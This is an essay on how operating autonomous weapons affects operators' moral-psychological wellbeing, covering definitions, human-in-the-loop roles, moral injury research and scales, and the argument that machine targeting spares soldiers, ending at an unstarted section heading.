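# Powerlessness, responsibility and mistrust: the moral-psychological wellbeing of people who operate autonomous weapons

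## What an operator of an autonomous weapon does

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Its operators, whatever their rank or title, are the people who set the area in which it may look for targets, switch it on or, with many designs, sit at a screen and can call it off. Most of the debate about such weapons concerns the law or the people they are used against. A smaller literature in military ethics looks at the operators' moral-psychological wellbeing, meaning how well they live with the moral side of what they have done, allowed or seen. Tine Molendijk, Lonneke Peperkamp and Sofie van der Maarel of the Netherlands Defence Academy called the subject underexplored in an abstract for the Asser Institute's *DILEMA 2023 Conference* (2023). How the work affects operators depends on what they do during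 a shift, which differs a good deal from one weapon to the next.

States have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon, but the main proposals overlap. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the US Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), a working draft from a United Nations expert group in Geneva, applies nearly the same test and adds that a weapon still counts when a human has set the parameters of its targets. On this view, an operator who tells a weapon to look for radars has not chosen a target. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2022), by the Dutch government's advisers on foreign affairs and international law (AIV and CAVV), uses a narrower definition, under which a weapon is autonomous only if nobody can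 stop the attack after launch. The wider definition is more useful for thinking about operators because it covers both those who can halt an attack and those who can only start one.

### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and diplomats usually describe the human's position by reference to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing.

An operator who is "in the loop" must approve each attack. The MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, works this way. Newspapers and politicians sometimes call it a killer robot, but the AIV and CAVV point out that this is wrong because a crew controls it remotely and can make adjustments at any time.

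A human on the loop watches the weapon and can stop it. The clearest cases are defences against missiles and aircraft. Breeze (2023), in *AI in Weapons Systems*, mentions the Patriot missile battery and the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects ships, as weapons that have had autonomous features for decades under a human who decides or authorises. A crew is in the loop when it must authorise each shot, but on the loop when the Phalanx runs in its automatic mode and the crew only monitors it, ready to order it to hold fire.

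When a weapon is "out of the loop", no human can intervene after activation. Aurel Sari's *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026) describes the Israeli Harpy, which a crew can launch into an area without knowing where any target is. The Harpy circles, searches for radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives on a match. If the radar stops emitting, the Harpy breaks off its attack. People remain in what Heyns (2017) called the wider decision-making loop, because they assembled the library and chose the area.

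The AIV and CAVV class the Harpy as only partially autonomous, because it cannot change its own targeting criteria and cannot start using force without a human. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, and the crew has nothing left to do after launch whichever label is used.

The Dutch advisers have given up the loop terms, which they found unhelpful in international talks, in favour of a five-level scale that Noel Sharkey devised and Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini developed. At level one, a human selects the target and starts the attack. At level two, the system suggests targets and a human chooses among them. At level three, the system selects the target and a human must approve. At level four, the system selects and attacks under a supervisor who can override it, and at level five it selects and attacks with no further human involvement. The scale is useful because it separates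 the first three levels, which are different jobs but all count as "in the loop". The older terms are still good enough for describing a person's position when the weapon fires.

### A supervisor's shift

Imagine a supervisor in charge of several armed drones that hunt mobile rocket launchers along a road.

An operator's work begins before launch, with setting limits on where, for how long and against what the drones may act. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon requires weapons to complete their attacks within a time frame and geographic area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. Defining the target type takes more work. Humans choose the criteria for a class of targets, build the profile that the machine compares with what it senses, and set how confident a match must be. Designers share this work with operators, so a supervisor may well use a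 profile that somebody else built. The profile can also rely on proxies for the features that matter in law. Sari notes that the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that learns the features of target types before a strike, classifies targets this way.

Choosing the confidence setting is a moral decision as well as a technical one, because whoever chooses it accepts a rate of error in advance. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 1,000 vehicles use the road and ten of them are launchers. If the setting catches 95 per cent of the launchers and mistakes 1 per cent of the other vehicles for launchers, the drones will mark nine or ten launchers and about ten other vehicles. A stricter setting would spare more of the other vehicles but let more launchers escape.

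The supervisor then activates the drones. Lawyers disagree about what this act amounts to. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) treats activation as the start of every attack that follows, and holds that users must satisfy themselves at that moment that each possible strike, anywhere in the area and at any time in the period, will be lawful. Sari argues that they cannot, because the law obliges attackers to verify the specific object they are about to hit. Sari divides that duty into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, determining the object's legal category, and confirming that this object is the one to be hit. A human can decide in advance that rocket launchers are lawful targets, but the machine has to determine after launch whether the object its sensor detects is a launcher or a civilian van. On either view, the supervisor has committed to attacks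 on objects that no human has yet picked out.

The operator then watches the weapon on a screen, which the Pentagon wants to be "readily understandable to trained operators". How much the operator can do with that information depends on time. In an example from the AIV and CAVV, a hypersonic missile arrives too fast for a human to react, but an air-defence system can respond in a split second. A supervisor's veto over that system is close to a formality. Drones that circle a road for an hour might give the supervisor time to look at each vehicle. Diplomats disagree about how much of this involvement amounts to "meaningful human control".

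A supervisor who dislikes what the screen shows can abort the attack. Aborting differs from approving in what happens if the operator does nothing. A drone pilot is in the loop, so no attack takes place without their approval, and hesitating spares the target for the moment. The supervisor is on the loop, so the attack goes ahead if they hesitate or do nothing.

Some designs mix the two. Under the Pentagon's rules, a weapon that cannot keep within its limits must end the engagement or obtain further operator input, so a supervisor may get an occasional request for approval among many attacks that need none. Sari doubts this will be popular, since handing the decision back to the operator slows the attack and is "operationally self-defeating". A weapon could instead break off the attack whenever it meets a legal question it cannot resolve, but this would happen often.

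The operator's last task is to review what the weapon hit. The UN group's 2026 draft requires the critical functions of such weapons to be traceable and explainable. Sari takes this to mean that operators may delegate a task to the machine only if they can anticipate how it will do the task and account afterwards for how it did it. The operator therefore has to explain the machine's choice of target.

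A drone pilot's work has the same stages as an autonomous weapon operator's. In NATO's procedure, staff develop and validate targets in advance, and those who carry out the strike must positively identify the target immediately before it. When a target appears at short notice, the same criteria apply in a compressed sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. The crew of a remotely piloted drone does much of this by hand and by eye.

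| Task | Crew of a remotely piloted drone | Supervisor of an autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Setting area, time and target type | Works within orders from commanders | Sets or confirms the limits before launch |
| Searching and tracking | Steers the aircraft and camera | Leaves it to the weapon |
| Confirming that this object is the target | Identifies it on screen, often with others | Leaves it to the weapon's matching, and may check if there is time |
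| Firing | Releases the missile | Does nothing, and the weapon fires |
| Stopping an attack | Withholds fire | Must step in |
| Reviewing the result | Watches the site after the strike | Examines what the weapon recorded |

The supervisor of an autonomous weapon no longer searches for targets, identifies them or fires. Searching and identifying are also how a crew comes to know the people it may kill, so giving up these tasks could remove both a burden and a source of certainty.

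### Software that recommends targets

Much of what the press describes as AI targeting involves decision-support systems rather than autonomous weapons. This software sifts intelligence and proposes targets to a human, who decides whether to attack and with what. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, discuss Lavender and Gospel, which Israel has used in Gaza, and the American Project Maven. Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and its operators later used it for targeting. For Sari, an autonomous weapon differs from such tools because it can select a target without a human.

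Evidence about targeting software is still relevant to autonomous weapons, because in both cases a person answers for a target that a machine selected and often has little besides the machine's own output to check it against. Assaad and Dorsey warn that using this software to speed up targeting encourages over-reliance on unverified outputs. They cite reporting that systems built to generate targets in large numbers contributed to strikes that increased civilian harm in Gaza. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) adds that decision-makers may be tempted to treat machine outputs as "moral insulation", with layers of computation and confidence scores between them and the harm. The temptation would be at least as strong for an operator who does not have to press the button.

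Recommendation software is an imperfect comparison for a supervised autonomous weapon because its user must act before anyone dies, whereas the weapon's supervisor need only refrain from acting. Studies of the software can show how people rely on a machine's judgement and whether they still feel responsible for the outcome, but they are a poorer guide to what it is like to watch an attack that one could have stopped.

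### Present use and the state of the rules

Sources differ on how common autonomous weapons are. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that they were not yet in widespread development, and that senior US officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had any, although US policy does not prohibit them. Sari, writing in August, treated the Harpy and the SPICE-250 as fielded systems that select their own targets. No treaty deals specifically with such weapons. The UN expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript, and on 21 November the states behind it met in Geneva to decide what to do next. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, who decide by consensus, told the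 group to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028 but put off deciding whether it will be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia held that existing law is enough, while campaigners counted 98 states that support a binding text or are open to negotiating one. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules.

### Better or worse off?

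Some defenders of autonomous weapons argue that a machine that picks the targets relieves soldiers of life-or-death decisions, and with them of moral injury, the lasting harm that can follow when people do or witness something that violates their moral beliefs. Molendijk and colleagues doubt this, and argue that the effect on operators depends on powerlessness, responsibility and (mis)trust. In 2023 they reported a lack of empirical data to address the question directly, so they reasoned from a study by Rauch and Ansari of US Air Force drone personnel, who are "in the loop", to operators of autonomous weapons, who are "on the loop". Unless someone has measured the wellbeing of autonomous-weapon operators since then, the evidence has to come from related cases: drone crews, users of recommendation software, and volunteers in experiments on control and blame.

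## Moral injury and moral-psychological wellbeing

Researchers disagree about which experiences cause moral injury and what kind of harm follows. Whether autonomous weapons would spare their operators moral injury therefore depends partly on how it is defined, and the same operator could count as injured under one definition but not another.

### Betrayal, transgression and conflict

The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay introduced the term in 1994 in *Achilles in Vietnam*, which compares Vietnam veterans with the warriors of Homer's *Iliad*. Achilles breaks down after his commander, Agamemnon, wrongs him, and Shay thought the same had happened to many veterans. In Shay's account, moral injury follows when someone with legitimate authority betrays what is right in a high-stakes situation. The soldier stops trusting other people and eventually changes as a person, which Shay called an "undoing of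 character". This account would fit a crew whose commander falsely assured them that engineers had tested a weapon among civilian traffic, if the weapon then destroyed a bus. It would not cover an operator who killed someone through carelessness, because nobody betrayed the operator. Litz and Walker (2025), in *Moral Injury*, also object that Shay never defined the limits of the concept and assumed that only combatants face moral challenges this severe.

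Brett Litz, a psychologist in the US veterans' health service, proposed a broader account with several colleagues in 2009. It starts from events that transgress a person's deeply held moral beliefs and expectations, whether the person commits the transgression, fails to act, witnesses it or is its victim. Litz's group called these "potentially morally injurious events" and kept the term moral injury for the lasting harm that may follow. Litz (2019) writes in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Moral Injury* that exposure to a transgression is necessary for moral injury but not sufficient. Two supervisors can therefore watch the same mistaken strike and only one suffer moral injury. Including failures to act matters for operators on the loop, whose typical failure would be not stopping an attack.

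The 2009 paper left the harm itself vague. Litz and Walker now define it as a change for the worse in how people see themselves and others, how harshly they judge, how they get on with others, what they feel, whether they harm or sabotage themselves, and whether life seems to have a point. The change must be severe enough to interfere with ordinary functioning. They also distinguish two subtypes, one in people who did wrong themselves, who tend towards shame and withdrawal, and one in people wronged by others, who tend towards anger and distrust. The second subtype includes the betrayed soldier Shay described.

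Tine Molendijk objects to the view of morality behind such definitions. In *Mensenwerk in een geweldsorganisatie* ("Human Work in an Organisation of Violence", 2026), an inaugural lecture at Radboud University, Molendijk complains that much of the literature treats people as carrying a moral code and getting hurt when they break it. *Toward an interdisciplinary conceptualization of moral injury* (Molendijk, 2018) had argued that people hold several moral commitments, some personal and others from their profession or society, and that these can conflict. The situations that injure soldiers usually force them to violate one value in order to honour another. Besides guilt, shame and anger, such situations can cause what Molendijk calls moral disorientation, a deep sense that the world is not as it ought to be, together with the painful realisation that this is how the world works.

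The lecture's main case is a Dutch veteran, Stephan, who served as a UN peacekeeper in Srebrenica, the Bosnian enclave where Serb forces murdered some 8,000 men and boys in July 1995. The mission had been largely unworkable from the start. The Dutch were supposed to deter Serb attacks and disarm the enclave, but they were too weak to do either, and their superiors often forbade them to intervene for fear of escalation. The soldiers joked that UN stood for "United Nothing" and wrote it on the walls. When the town fell, Stephan retreated under fire with thousands of refugees. He and a colleague found a stalled cart full of people who could not walk, pulled it for a while, and then had to let go. About 20,000 people crowded into the area around the Dutch base at Potočari, where two days later the peacekeepers helped separate the men from the women and children.

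Years later, speaking to Molendijk, Stephan asked himself whether he felt guilty. He answered that people could tell him a thousand times that he couldn't have done anything, "but I was there. We could, did nothing." He said of the Dutch government and the United Nations, "They did nothing for us there and nothing for us here."

Shay's account explains the bitterness of that last remark, and Litz's covers the failure to protect and the horror of watching. Stephan counts as injured on either account, without drawing on Molendijk's. The 2009 definition does not exclude conflicts of value, since a person who must break one deeply held belief to keep another has still broken one. Litz and Walker's examples even include the peacekeepers in Rwanda whose mandate forbade offensive action while militias killed civilians in front of them.

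Molendijk explains why reassurance does so little for someone like Stephan. If moral injury came only from breaking a code, showing the person that they had no real choice should help. Stephan has heard this and it does not comfort him, because having no acceptable choice was what made the experience so terrible. Other Dutch veterans describe something similar in *Engaging in moral learning*, a study of their conversations with military chaplains. The injury had affected how they saw goodness in themselves, in other people and in the world, often decades after the events.

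An operator could face such a conflict from the control room. For example, one of the drones hunting rocket launchers might find a real launcher next to a clinic. If the supervisor lets the attack run, patients may die, and if the supervisor stops it, the launcher may fire on friendly troops. Although the machine selected the target, the supervisor still faces the conflict because they can abort the attack.

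### Telling moral injury apart from other troubles

A hypothetical supervisor failed to stop an attack that killed a family in a van. A year later, the supervisor thinks of themselves as a murderer, avoids their children, has stopped going to church and drinks enough to put their job at risk. This is a clear case of moral injury. Several other conditions resemble it, and an army that confuses them will misjudge how its operators are doing and what would help them.

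Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is the condition closest to moral injury. *Moral Injury and PTSD* explains that psychiatrists have generally thought of PTSD as a disorder of fear. An operator whose control station came under rocket fire, and who now jumps at every bang and cannot bear to enter the building, shows the typical pattern. The supervisor in the van case, by contrast, was never in danger. Still, the two conditions often occur together, and both can bring intrusive memories, avoidance of reminders and a loss of pleasure. Litz and Walker point out that many morally injurious events also meet the official definition of a traumatic event, but that people can develop a serious moral injury from events that do not. The criteria for PTSD also do not distinguish people who blame themselves from people who blame others. Rates of PTSD among drone crews can therefore miss moral injury.

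Ordinary guilt is a normal response to doing wrong, and Litz and Walker warn against treating it as an illness. An operator who draws the search area carelessly, so that the weapon wrecks a farmer's empty barn, ought to feel guilty. If the operator reports the mistake, helps arrange compensation and draws the next area more carefully, the guilt will probably fade. In moral injury, people condemn themselves as a whole and not only what they did, and their guilt damages the relationships that might have helped them.

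Burnout results from chronic stress at work and consists of exhaustion, cynicism about the job and a feeling of getting nothing done. It need not have anything to do with right and wrong. A supervisor who spends a year of night shifts watching screens on which almost nothing happens may burn out without ever seeing an attack. Better rosters and a long holiday might help this supervisor a good deal but would do little for the supervisor who killed the family.

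Moral distress differs from moral injury mainly in severity. Litz and Walker describe a scale of moral troubles that starts with moral frustration, a passing annoyance at problems the person has no direct part in, such as inaction on global warming. Moral distress comes from a specific, alarming event that involves the person and disturbs their mood and work, but it is not severe enough to be a clinical problem. For example, a commander might order a supervisor to run the weapon with a looser confidence setting than the supervisor thinks right. The supervisor argues, loses, sleeps badly for some weeks and keeps functioning. Self-help or a talk with a chaplain may be enough to treat this moral distress, but it could turn into moral injury if the setting later killed someone. Because the two differ in degree, any cut-off between them will be somewhat arbitrary.

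### What the questionnaires measure

Researchers have mostly used the Moral Injury Events Scale (MIES), which Bill Nash, a combat-stress expert, wrote for a study of deployed US Marines. People rate its nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Three statements concern acting against one's values, failing to act, and witnessing wrongdoing, and each is paired with another about whether the experience troubles the person. The last three concern betrayal by leaders, fellow service members and people outside the military.

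A high total on the MIES is hard to interpret because it combines scores for what happened with scores for how the person feels about it. An operator who gives a 6 for having acted against their values and a 1 for being troubled by it adds seven points to the total, the same as one who gives a 4 and a 3. Respondents can also report distress about an event they say never happened. "Troubled" describes little of a condition that can wreck a person's faith, friendships and self-respect. Litz and Walker conclude that the scale does not validly measure moral injury as an outcome, although many researchers have used it that way.

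Two nationally representative studies of US veterans give a rough idea of exposure to potentially morally injurious events. In these studies, 10.8 to 18.8 per cent of veterans reported transgressions of their own, 25.5 to 27.9 per cent reported transgressions by others, and 25.5 to 41.1 per cent reported betrayal. The ranges probably reflect how strongly veterans had to agree with a statement to be counted. These figures measure exposure, and Litz and Walker knew of no large study of how many people have moral injury itself.

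Litz and colleagues published the Moral Injury Outcome Scale (MIOS) in 2022 to measure moral injury. Its developers interviewed hundreds of service members and veterans in the United States, Israel, England, Canada and Australia about the lasting effects of morally injurious events. They also interviewed therapists, then removed whatever overlapped with PTSD and depression. Respondents first say whether they did something against their moral code, saw others do so, or were directly affected by what others did. They then rate 14 statements about the past month, seven on shame and seven on violated trust, with their worst event in mind. They also answer eight questions about how far these problems interfere with daily life. As a working rule, Litz and Walker advise clinicians to assume a clinically significant moral injury if a person rates at least three symptoms 3 or 4 and at least two of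 the functioning questions 4 or 5.

They admit that there is too little research to set a proper threshold. Nor has anyone yet shown how well the MIOS separates moral injury from related conditions, or whether it predicts anything that older scales do not. They still rate it highly, but Litz helped to create it. A rival, the Moral Injury and Distress Scale, has the advantage that its makers tested it on three occupational groups, though scores taken two weeks apart correlated rather poorly (0.68).

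The MIOS is also difficult to apply to operators because it ties symptoms to a single worst event, and a supervisor might watch hundreds of attacks without any one standing out. Litz and Walker accept that this method overlooks cumulative harm, and suggest that researchers study the "moral scars" of chronic exposure separately.

The weakness of the older scales has held back the field. Litz and Walker found 288 empirical studies since 2009 that mentioned moral injury in the title or abstract. Of these, 86 were peer-reviewed and mainly about the subject, and only 14 had acceptable internal validity in their judgement, which they admit was subjective. The better studies suggest that the effects depend on the kind of event. People who reported their own transgressions had more guilt, self-blame and intrusive memories than those who reported other events, while people who had been wronged by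 others fared worse socially. A five-year study found that people exposed to such events more often had more severe guilt and a higher risk of suicide, especially if they could not forgive themselves or felt cut off from others.

### Diagnosis and treatment

Moral injury is not an official psychiatric diagnosis. Litz and Walker treat it as a syndrome that varies by degree and compare it to chronic fatigue and irritable bowel, which doctors recognised and treated without a clear disease category. They add that insurers and courts usually want a yes-or-no answer, so clinicians still need some criterion. Until recently, clinicians had no standard interview for moral injury. *Mapping moral injury* (de Goede, Boelen and colleagues, 2026) presents a structured interview for military veterans, which its developers explicitly call non-diagnostic. It helps clinicians describe the events and their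 effects and plan treatment.

The evidence on treatment is limited. *The role of measurement in moral injury care* lists four therapies that have been tested in at least one randomised or pilot trial: Adaptive Disclosure, Building Spiritual Strength, Impact of Killing, and Trauma-Informed Guilt Reduction. In the original form of Adaptive Disclosure, the patient confesses aloud to an imagined, compassionate moral authority, such as a grandparent, and uses the response to plan how to make amends. In one trial, Trauma-Informed Guilt Reduction lowered guilt, depression and PTSD symptoms more than supportive counselling did, but it did not improve daily functioning any more than the counselling did.

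Researchers ran all of these trials before they had scales for the symptoms of moral injury. They therefore selected patients by a stand-in, usually PTSD, and could have excluded people with a moral injury but no PTSD. According to Litz and Walker, no trial had shown by the start of 2025 that a therapy reduces moral injury and the impairment it causes. *Moral injury prevention and intervention* (2025) cites a review of treatments published between 2015 and 2022 that found considerable uncertainty about the best approach, because many of the studies were of poor quality.

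Most existing therapies aim to correct an exaggerated sense of blame, so they offer little to a person whose leaders betrayed them, or to one who really is to blame. Litz and Walker would put more weight on rebuilding relationships and doing good for others. This is plausible, but they present it as a prediction that still needs testing. Armed forces therefore cannot assume they can repair whatever moral injuries a new weapon causes.

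### The operator who feels nothing

An operator's wellbeing is harder to judge when the operator does not suffer at all. Suppose a drone misidentifies a builder's van as a rocket launcher and kills the four people inside. The supervisor had a few seconds to look, noticed nothing wrong and did not abort the strike. An inquiry finds no fault. The supervisor reads its report, accepts that the dead were civilians, feels nothing, sleeps soundly and returns to work.

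In clinical terms, the supervisor does not have moral injury, because Litz and Walker's definition requires both symptoms and trouble functioning, and the supervisor has neither. If the supervisor thinks nothing went against their moral code, they will answer no to the opening questions of the Moral Injury Outcome Scale (MIOS) and never reach the items about symptoms.

There are reasons to leave it there. The supervisor did nothing blameworthy, and their misery would not help the dead. It might also make them worse at the job, since a frightened supervisor may abort sound attacks or freeze at the next doubtful one. It would also be presumptuous for a psychologist to tell a healthy person that they ought to be in pain.

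Other researchers reject the idea that moral injury is only a clinical matter. Atuel (2021) argues that it also has dimensions of morality and character, and asks how the "undoing of character" that Shay described relates to the symptoms clinicians treat. Cappuccio, Galliott and Alnajjar (2024), in *A Taste of Armageddon*, apply a similar idea to autonomous weapons and treat moral injury as a deterioration of character. On a view like theirs, a person could be injured and feel fine. The supervisor's calm after four deaths may itself be a moral injury if the same deaths would have shaken them at the start of their career.

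The philosopher Jesse Glenn Gray, who served in the Second World War, had a similar worry about himself. He wrote in his wartime diary that he hoped certain deaths would not weigh too heavily on his conscience, but that it would disturb him if they did not. Litz and Walker give a similar example from civilian life. A man opens his car door without checking the mirror, and a child on a bicycle rides into it and dies. Few people would want him to suffer for the rest of his life, but most would find it chilling if he went home and enjoyed his dinner.

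The untroubled supervisor seems to lack a fitting response, rather than a certain amount of pain. A fitting response includes understanding what happened and one's own part in it, caring about the people who died, and acting accordingly. Supervisors who seem to feel nothing can be in very different states. One may be numb and break down two years later. Another may have come to terms with the deaths, and shows it by pressing the engineers to fix the target profile and answering the families' questions honestly. A third may think the deaths were the machine's doing and not their concern, which is a form of moral disengagement, a way of thinking that switches off self-blame. All three would look healthy on a symptom scale the week after the strike, but only the second is living well with what happened.

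One could object that this concept of health includes a moral judgement, but the term "moral-psychological wellbeing" is useful because it makes the judgement explicit. A doctor should not treat the indifferent supervisor for a disorder, but an army has good reason to worry about that supervisor, because someone who does not care about a past mistake will probably not look very hard for future ones. Conversely, a supervisor who grieves for a month after such a strike has symptoms, but may be responding to it better than anyone else in the room.

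If rates of guilt and shame fell after an air force introduced autonomous drones, that would not by itself show that autonomy had protected operators. They might be making fewer terrible choices, or they might have stopped seeing the deaths as anything to do with them. Researchers could not tell these explanations apart using the MIES and the MIOS. They would have to ask operators what they think happened, whom they think it happened to and what they did about it afterwards.

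### Where the three factors come from

In their abstract for the Asser Institute, Molendijk, Peperkamp and van der Maarel compared research on moral injury with the debate on autonomous weapons and found that powerlessness, responsibility and (mis)trust are central to both. Veterans with moral injuries talk about having been powerless, what they were responsible for and whom they can no longer trust. In the debate on autonomous weapons, engineers, lawyers and philosophers discuss human control, accountability and whether people can trust the machine. The three researchers therefore took these themes as the factors most likely to shape the wellbeing of future operators.

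Stephan's few sentences contain all three. He could do nothing, he was there, and the government and the UN did nothing for him.

The weapons debate and research on moral injury use similar words but mean different things by them. According to Molendijk and her colleagues, the weapons debate approaches each theme in an abstract and calculating way, while research on moral injury deals with how people experience and make sense of it.

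| Theme | In the debate on autonomous weapons | In the life of the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A balance of power between human and machine | Whether what I do makes any difference, or whether I am powerless |
| Responsibility | A fixed sum of accountability to divide among those involved | Whether I did my duty and lived up to my values, or failed morally |
| Trust | A calculated risk that the system will go wrong | Whether those I depend on will stand by me, or betray me |

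A designer can truthfully say that a supervisor with a five-second veto has the power to stop an attack. But if five seconds are too few to understand the situation, the supervisor will still feel powerless, and may feel worse than if there had been no veto. Similarly, an operator may believe that a weapon misidentifies one object in a hundred and accept that risk, but feel that their trust was betrayed on learning that the manufacturer and the commander both knew the true figure was five in a hundred.

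The contrast is sharpest for responsibility. Blaming the programmer or the commander may not ease the operator's distress, even though the zero-sum picture implies that it should, because it reduces the operator's share of the blame. Discussing therapy, Litz and Walker argue that patients' pain and isolation may stay the same even if they come to see themselves as 40 per cent culpable rather than 100 per cent. Molendijk and her colleagues go further, arguing that people can feel they have failed morally when they did nothing objectively wrong, which they call tragic remorse.

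This is a reasonable way to choose factors, but a theme isn't necessarily a cause just because two groups of writers discuss it. Only a study of operators over time could show how much each factor matters. The list is also probably incomplete. An earlier review, *Contextual dimensions of moral injury* (Molendijk, Verkoren and colleagues, 2022), also covers spiritual, political and societal influences, and Molendijk's lecture describes how hard it is for veterans to talk about their experiences when society sees them only as heroes, villains or victims. An operator who believes the war is unjust may suffer for that reason, however the weapon is designed.

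Another problem is that Molendijk and her colleagues treat mistrust as something that affects wellbeing, while half of the symptom items on the MIOS measure damaged trust as part of the injury. A survey finding that operators who mistrust their commanders have more moral injury could therefore be true almost by definition. To learn whether trust protects anyone, researchers would need to measure it before anything goes wrong and again afterwards.

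## The argument that autonomous weapons would spare their operators

The argument grew out of a defence of remotely piloted drones. In 2010 Bradley Strawser, a philosopher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, argued that a military acting justly has a duty to use armed drones in place of crewed aircraft whenever it can do so without losing significant capability. A drone pilot is beyond the reach of enemy fire. Strawser saw this as continuing "a long historical trajectory of removing a warrior ever farther from his foe", a phrase quoted in 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014).

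Strawser derived the duty from what he called the principle of unnecessary risk, which *Killing from a Safe Distance* (Olsthoorn, 2022) gives in full. If X orders Y to achieve a good goal, X must, other things being equal, choose a means that does not violate justice, make the world worse or expose Y to potentially lethal risk, unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that no safer means could. A commander who can destroy a rocket launcher equally well with a drone or a low-flying jet must therefore send the drone. The principle does not support a state whose goal is unjust, and it covers only risks to life.

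Strawser did not extend the duty to autonomous weapons. Other reasons can override the principle, and he thought the objections to letting machines choose targets were strong enough to do so.

Erich Riesen, then a doctoral student in philosophy at the University of Colorado, objected that Strawser "stacks the deck" by counting only lethal risk, when depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress and guilt also do soldiers severe harm. Under Riesen's extended principle, states should avoid exposing their soldiers to unnecessary "moral, psychological, and lethal risk", where moral risk means the risk of becoming culpable for something terrible. He made this case in the *Journal of Military Ethics* in 2022 and summarised it on the Blog of the APA in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022).

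### The five premises

The argument can be set out like this:

1. A state must not expose its personnel to harm that its mission does not require.
2. Psychological harm counts.
3. Deciding to kill causes such harm.
4. Handing target selection to a machine removes that cause and adds no equal one.
5. No weightier reason stands against it.

Therefore the state has a prima facie duty to use autonomous weapons.

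A prima facie duty is one that binds unless something outweighs it. The first four premises are enough to establish such a duty, but the fifth must also hold before a state acts on it. Riesen says he has shown only that there are strong moral reasons for developing these weapons, and that anyone who wants to ban them must give stronger reasons for doing so.

Riesen asks only that an autonomous weapon follow the laws of war as well as the average human-controlled system does, for example in telling civilians from combatants and recognising surrender. This makes the argument stronger than it may look, because the machine doesn't have to fight more ethically than people. If both systems kill the same people and make the same number of mistakes, the people attacked are no worse off, and the state can spare its pilots a great deal of misery. It would then be hard to explain to a pilot's family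 why the state had insisted on human control.

Riesen also thinks the moral burden of war now falls on the wrong people. Men and women in their late teens and twenties carry much of it, although others chose the wars. He argues that autonomous weapons would move responsibility for mistakes up the chain of command and out to manufacturers, governments and the international bodies that decide how many errors are tolerable.

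Riesen's second argument is that robots could put the enemy and civilians at less risk. Because no soldier dies when a robot is destroyed, it can wait longer before shooting, require more certainty about its target or use non-lethal force. Fewer wrongful deaths would presumably leave operators with fewer to regret. But Riesen concedes that this applies equally to remotely piloted drones, so it gives no reason to prefer a machine that selects its own targets.

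### Risks that soldiers ought to take

The main objection to premise 1 comes from Michael Walzer, a philosopher of just war. He holds that soldiers must not only avoid intending civilian deaths but also try to reduce them, and accept some danger to themselves to do so. Olsthoorn illustrates the worry with NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, which killed about 500 civilians while NATO lost no lives. The military ethicist Martin Cook remarked that the bombing would have been more precise if the aircraft had flown lower, at greater risk to their crews.

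Olsthoorn replies that drones may remove this trade-off. A drone can fly low and slowly without endangering its pilot, so sending a crewed aircraft instead might put both the crew and the local population in more danger just to prove the crew's valour. But he adds that militaries also use drones where they would never have sent a crewed aircraft, and without drones those attacks would not have happened.

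Walzer's objection also applies to psychological harm. Suppose supervisors who study each vehicle closely spare more civilians, but remember the faces of those they did not spare. Their distress is then a necessary part of doing the job properly, and the principle of unnecessary risk gives the state no reason to remove it. Riesen can answer that his argument covers only weapons that match human-controlled systems, so the extra scrutiny would save nobody. This answer works if the choice is between a human and a machine. But a machine with an attentive supervisor might do better than either alone, and then the mission would still require the supervisor to look.

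In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) defend autonomous weapons on the condition that they redistribute risk fairly, and think that some would meet this condition. A weapon that spared its operators distress by putting more civilians in danger would presumably not meet it.

One can also ask whether the harm is unnecessary if an army has other ways to reduce it. Riesen says no other feasible method would reduce the risk as much. The Strategy Bridge's *Moral Philosophy as a Force Protection Measure* asks whether the US military has done enough to prepare combatants for the moral tension of doing violence to prevent violence. Such training might help soldiers who would otherwise tell themselves that everyone they kill is evil, or that all killing is wrong. Riesen could fairly respond that trained soldiers would still be killing, and that no trial has yet shown that a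 therapy reduces moral injury. But an army can train its operators whatever weapon they use, so the benefit that matters is how much further autonomy would reduce the harm than good training and care alone.

### Counting guilt and blame as harm

Premise 2 is the easiest to accept. An army that armours its trucks against shrapnel should also care if a pilot becomes suicidal. In *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury*, Enemark likewise suggests that drone violence can be judged by the moral injury that killing can cause the killer.

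Premise 2 is sound if it covers moral injury and disabling psychological illness, but not if it covers all distress, because grief after a mistaken strike can be a fitting response.

Riesen's idea of moral risk is more doubtful. He imagines a house that shelters three important terrorists and three civilians. Either a commander decides alone whether to bomb it, or a panel of four military ethicists, three civilians and four commanders decides by blind majority vote. Suppose both would wrongly order the strike. Riesen prefers the panel because he thinks blame is like pain, in that it is worse for one person to suffer 100 units than for 100 people to suffer one unit each. As an invented example, suppose the badness of blame for each person is the square of the amount they bear. The badness is then 121 for a commander who bears 11 units, but 11 in total for eleven panellists who bear one unit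 each.

This wrongly assumes that people can divide blame among themselves. Two people who plan a murder together are not each half as guilty as a lone murderer. If everyone who votes for the wrongful strike is as culpable as the commander would have been, the panel has produced at least six culpable people where there would have been one. Riesen has a better reply, though it concerns psychology rather than blame. Answering a reader's comment, he writes that his "hunch" is that sharing responsibility helps to protect people from post-traumatic stress, which could be true even if each person's blame is no smaller.

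### What it is about killing that does the harm

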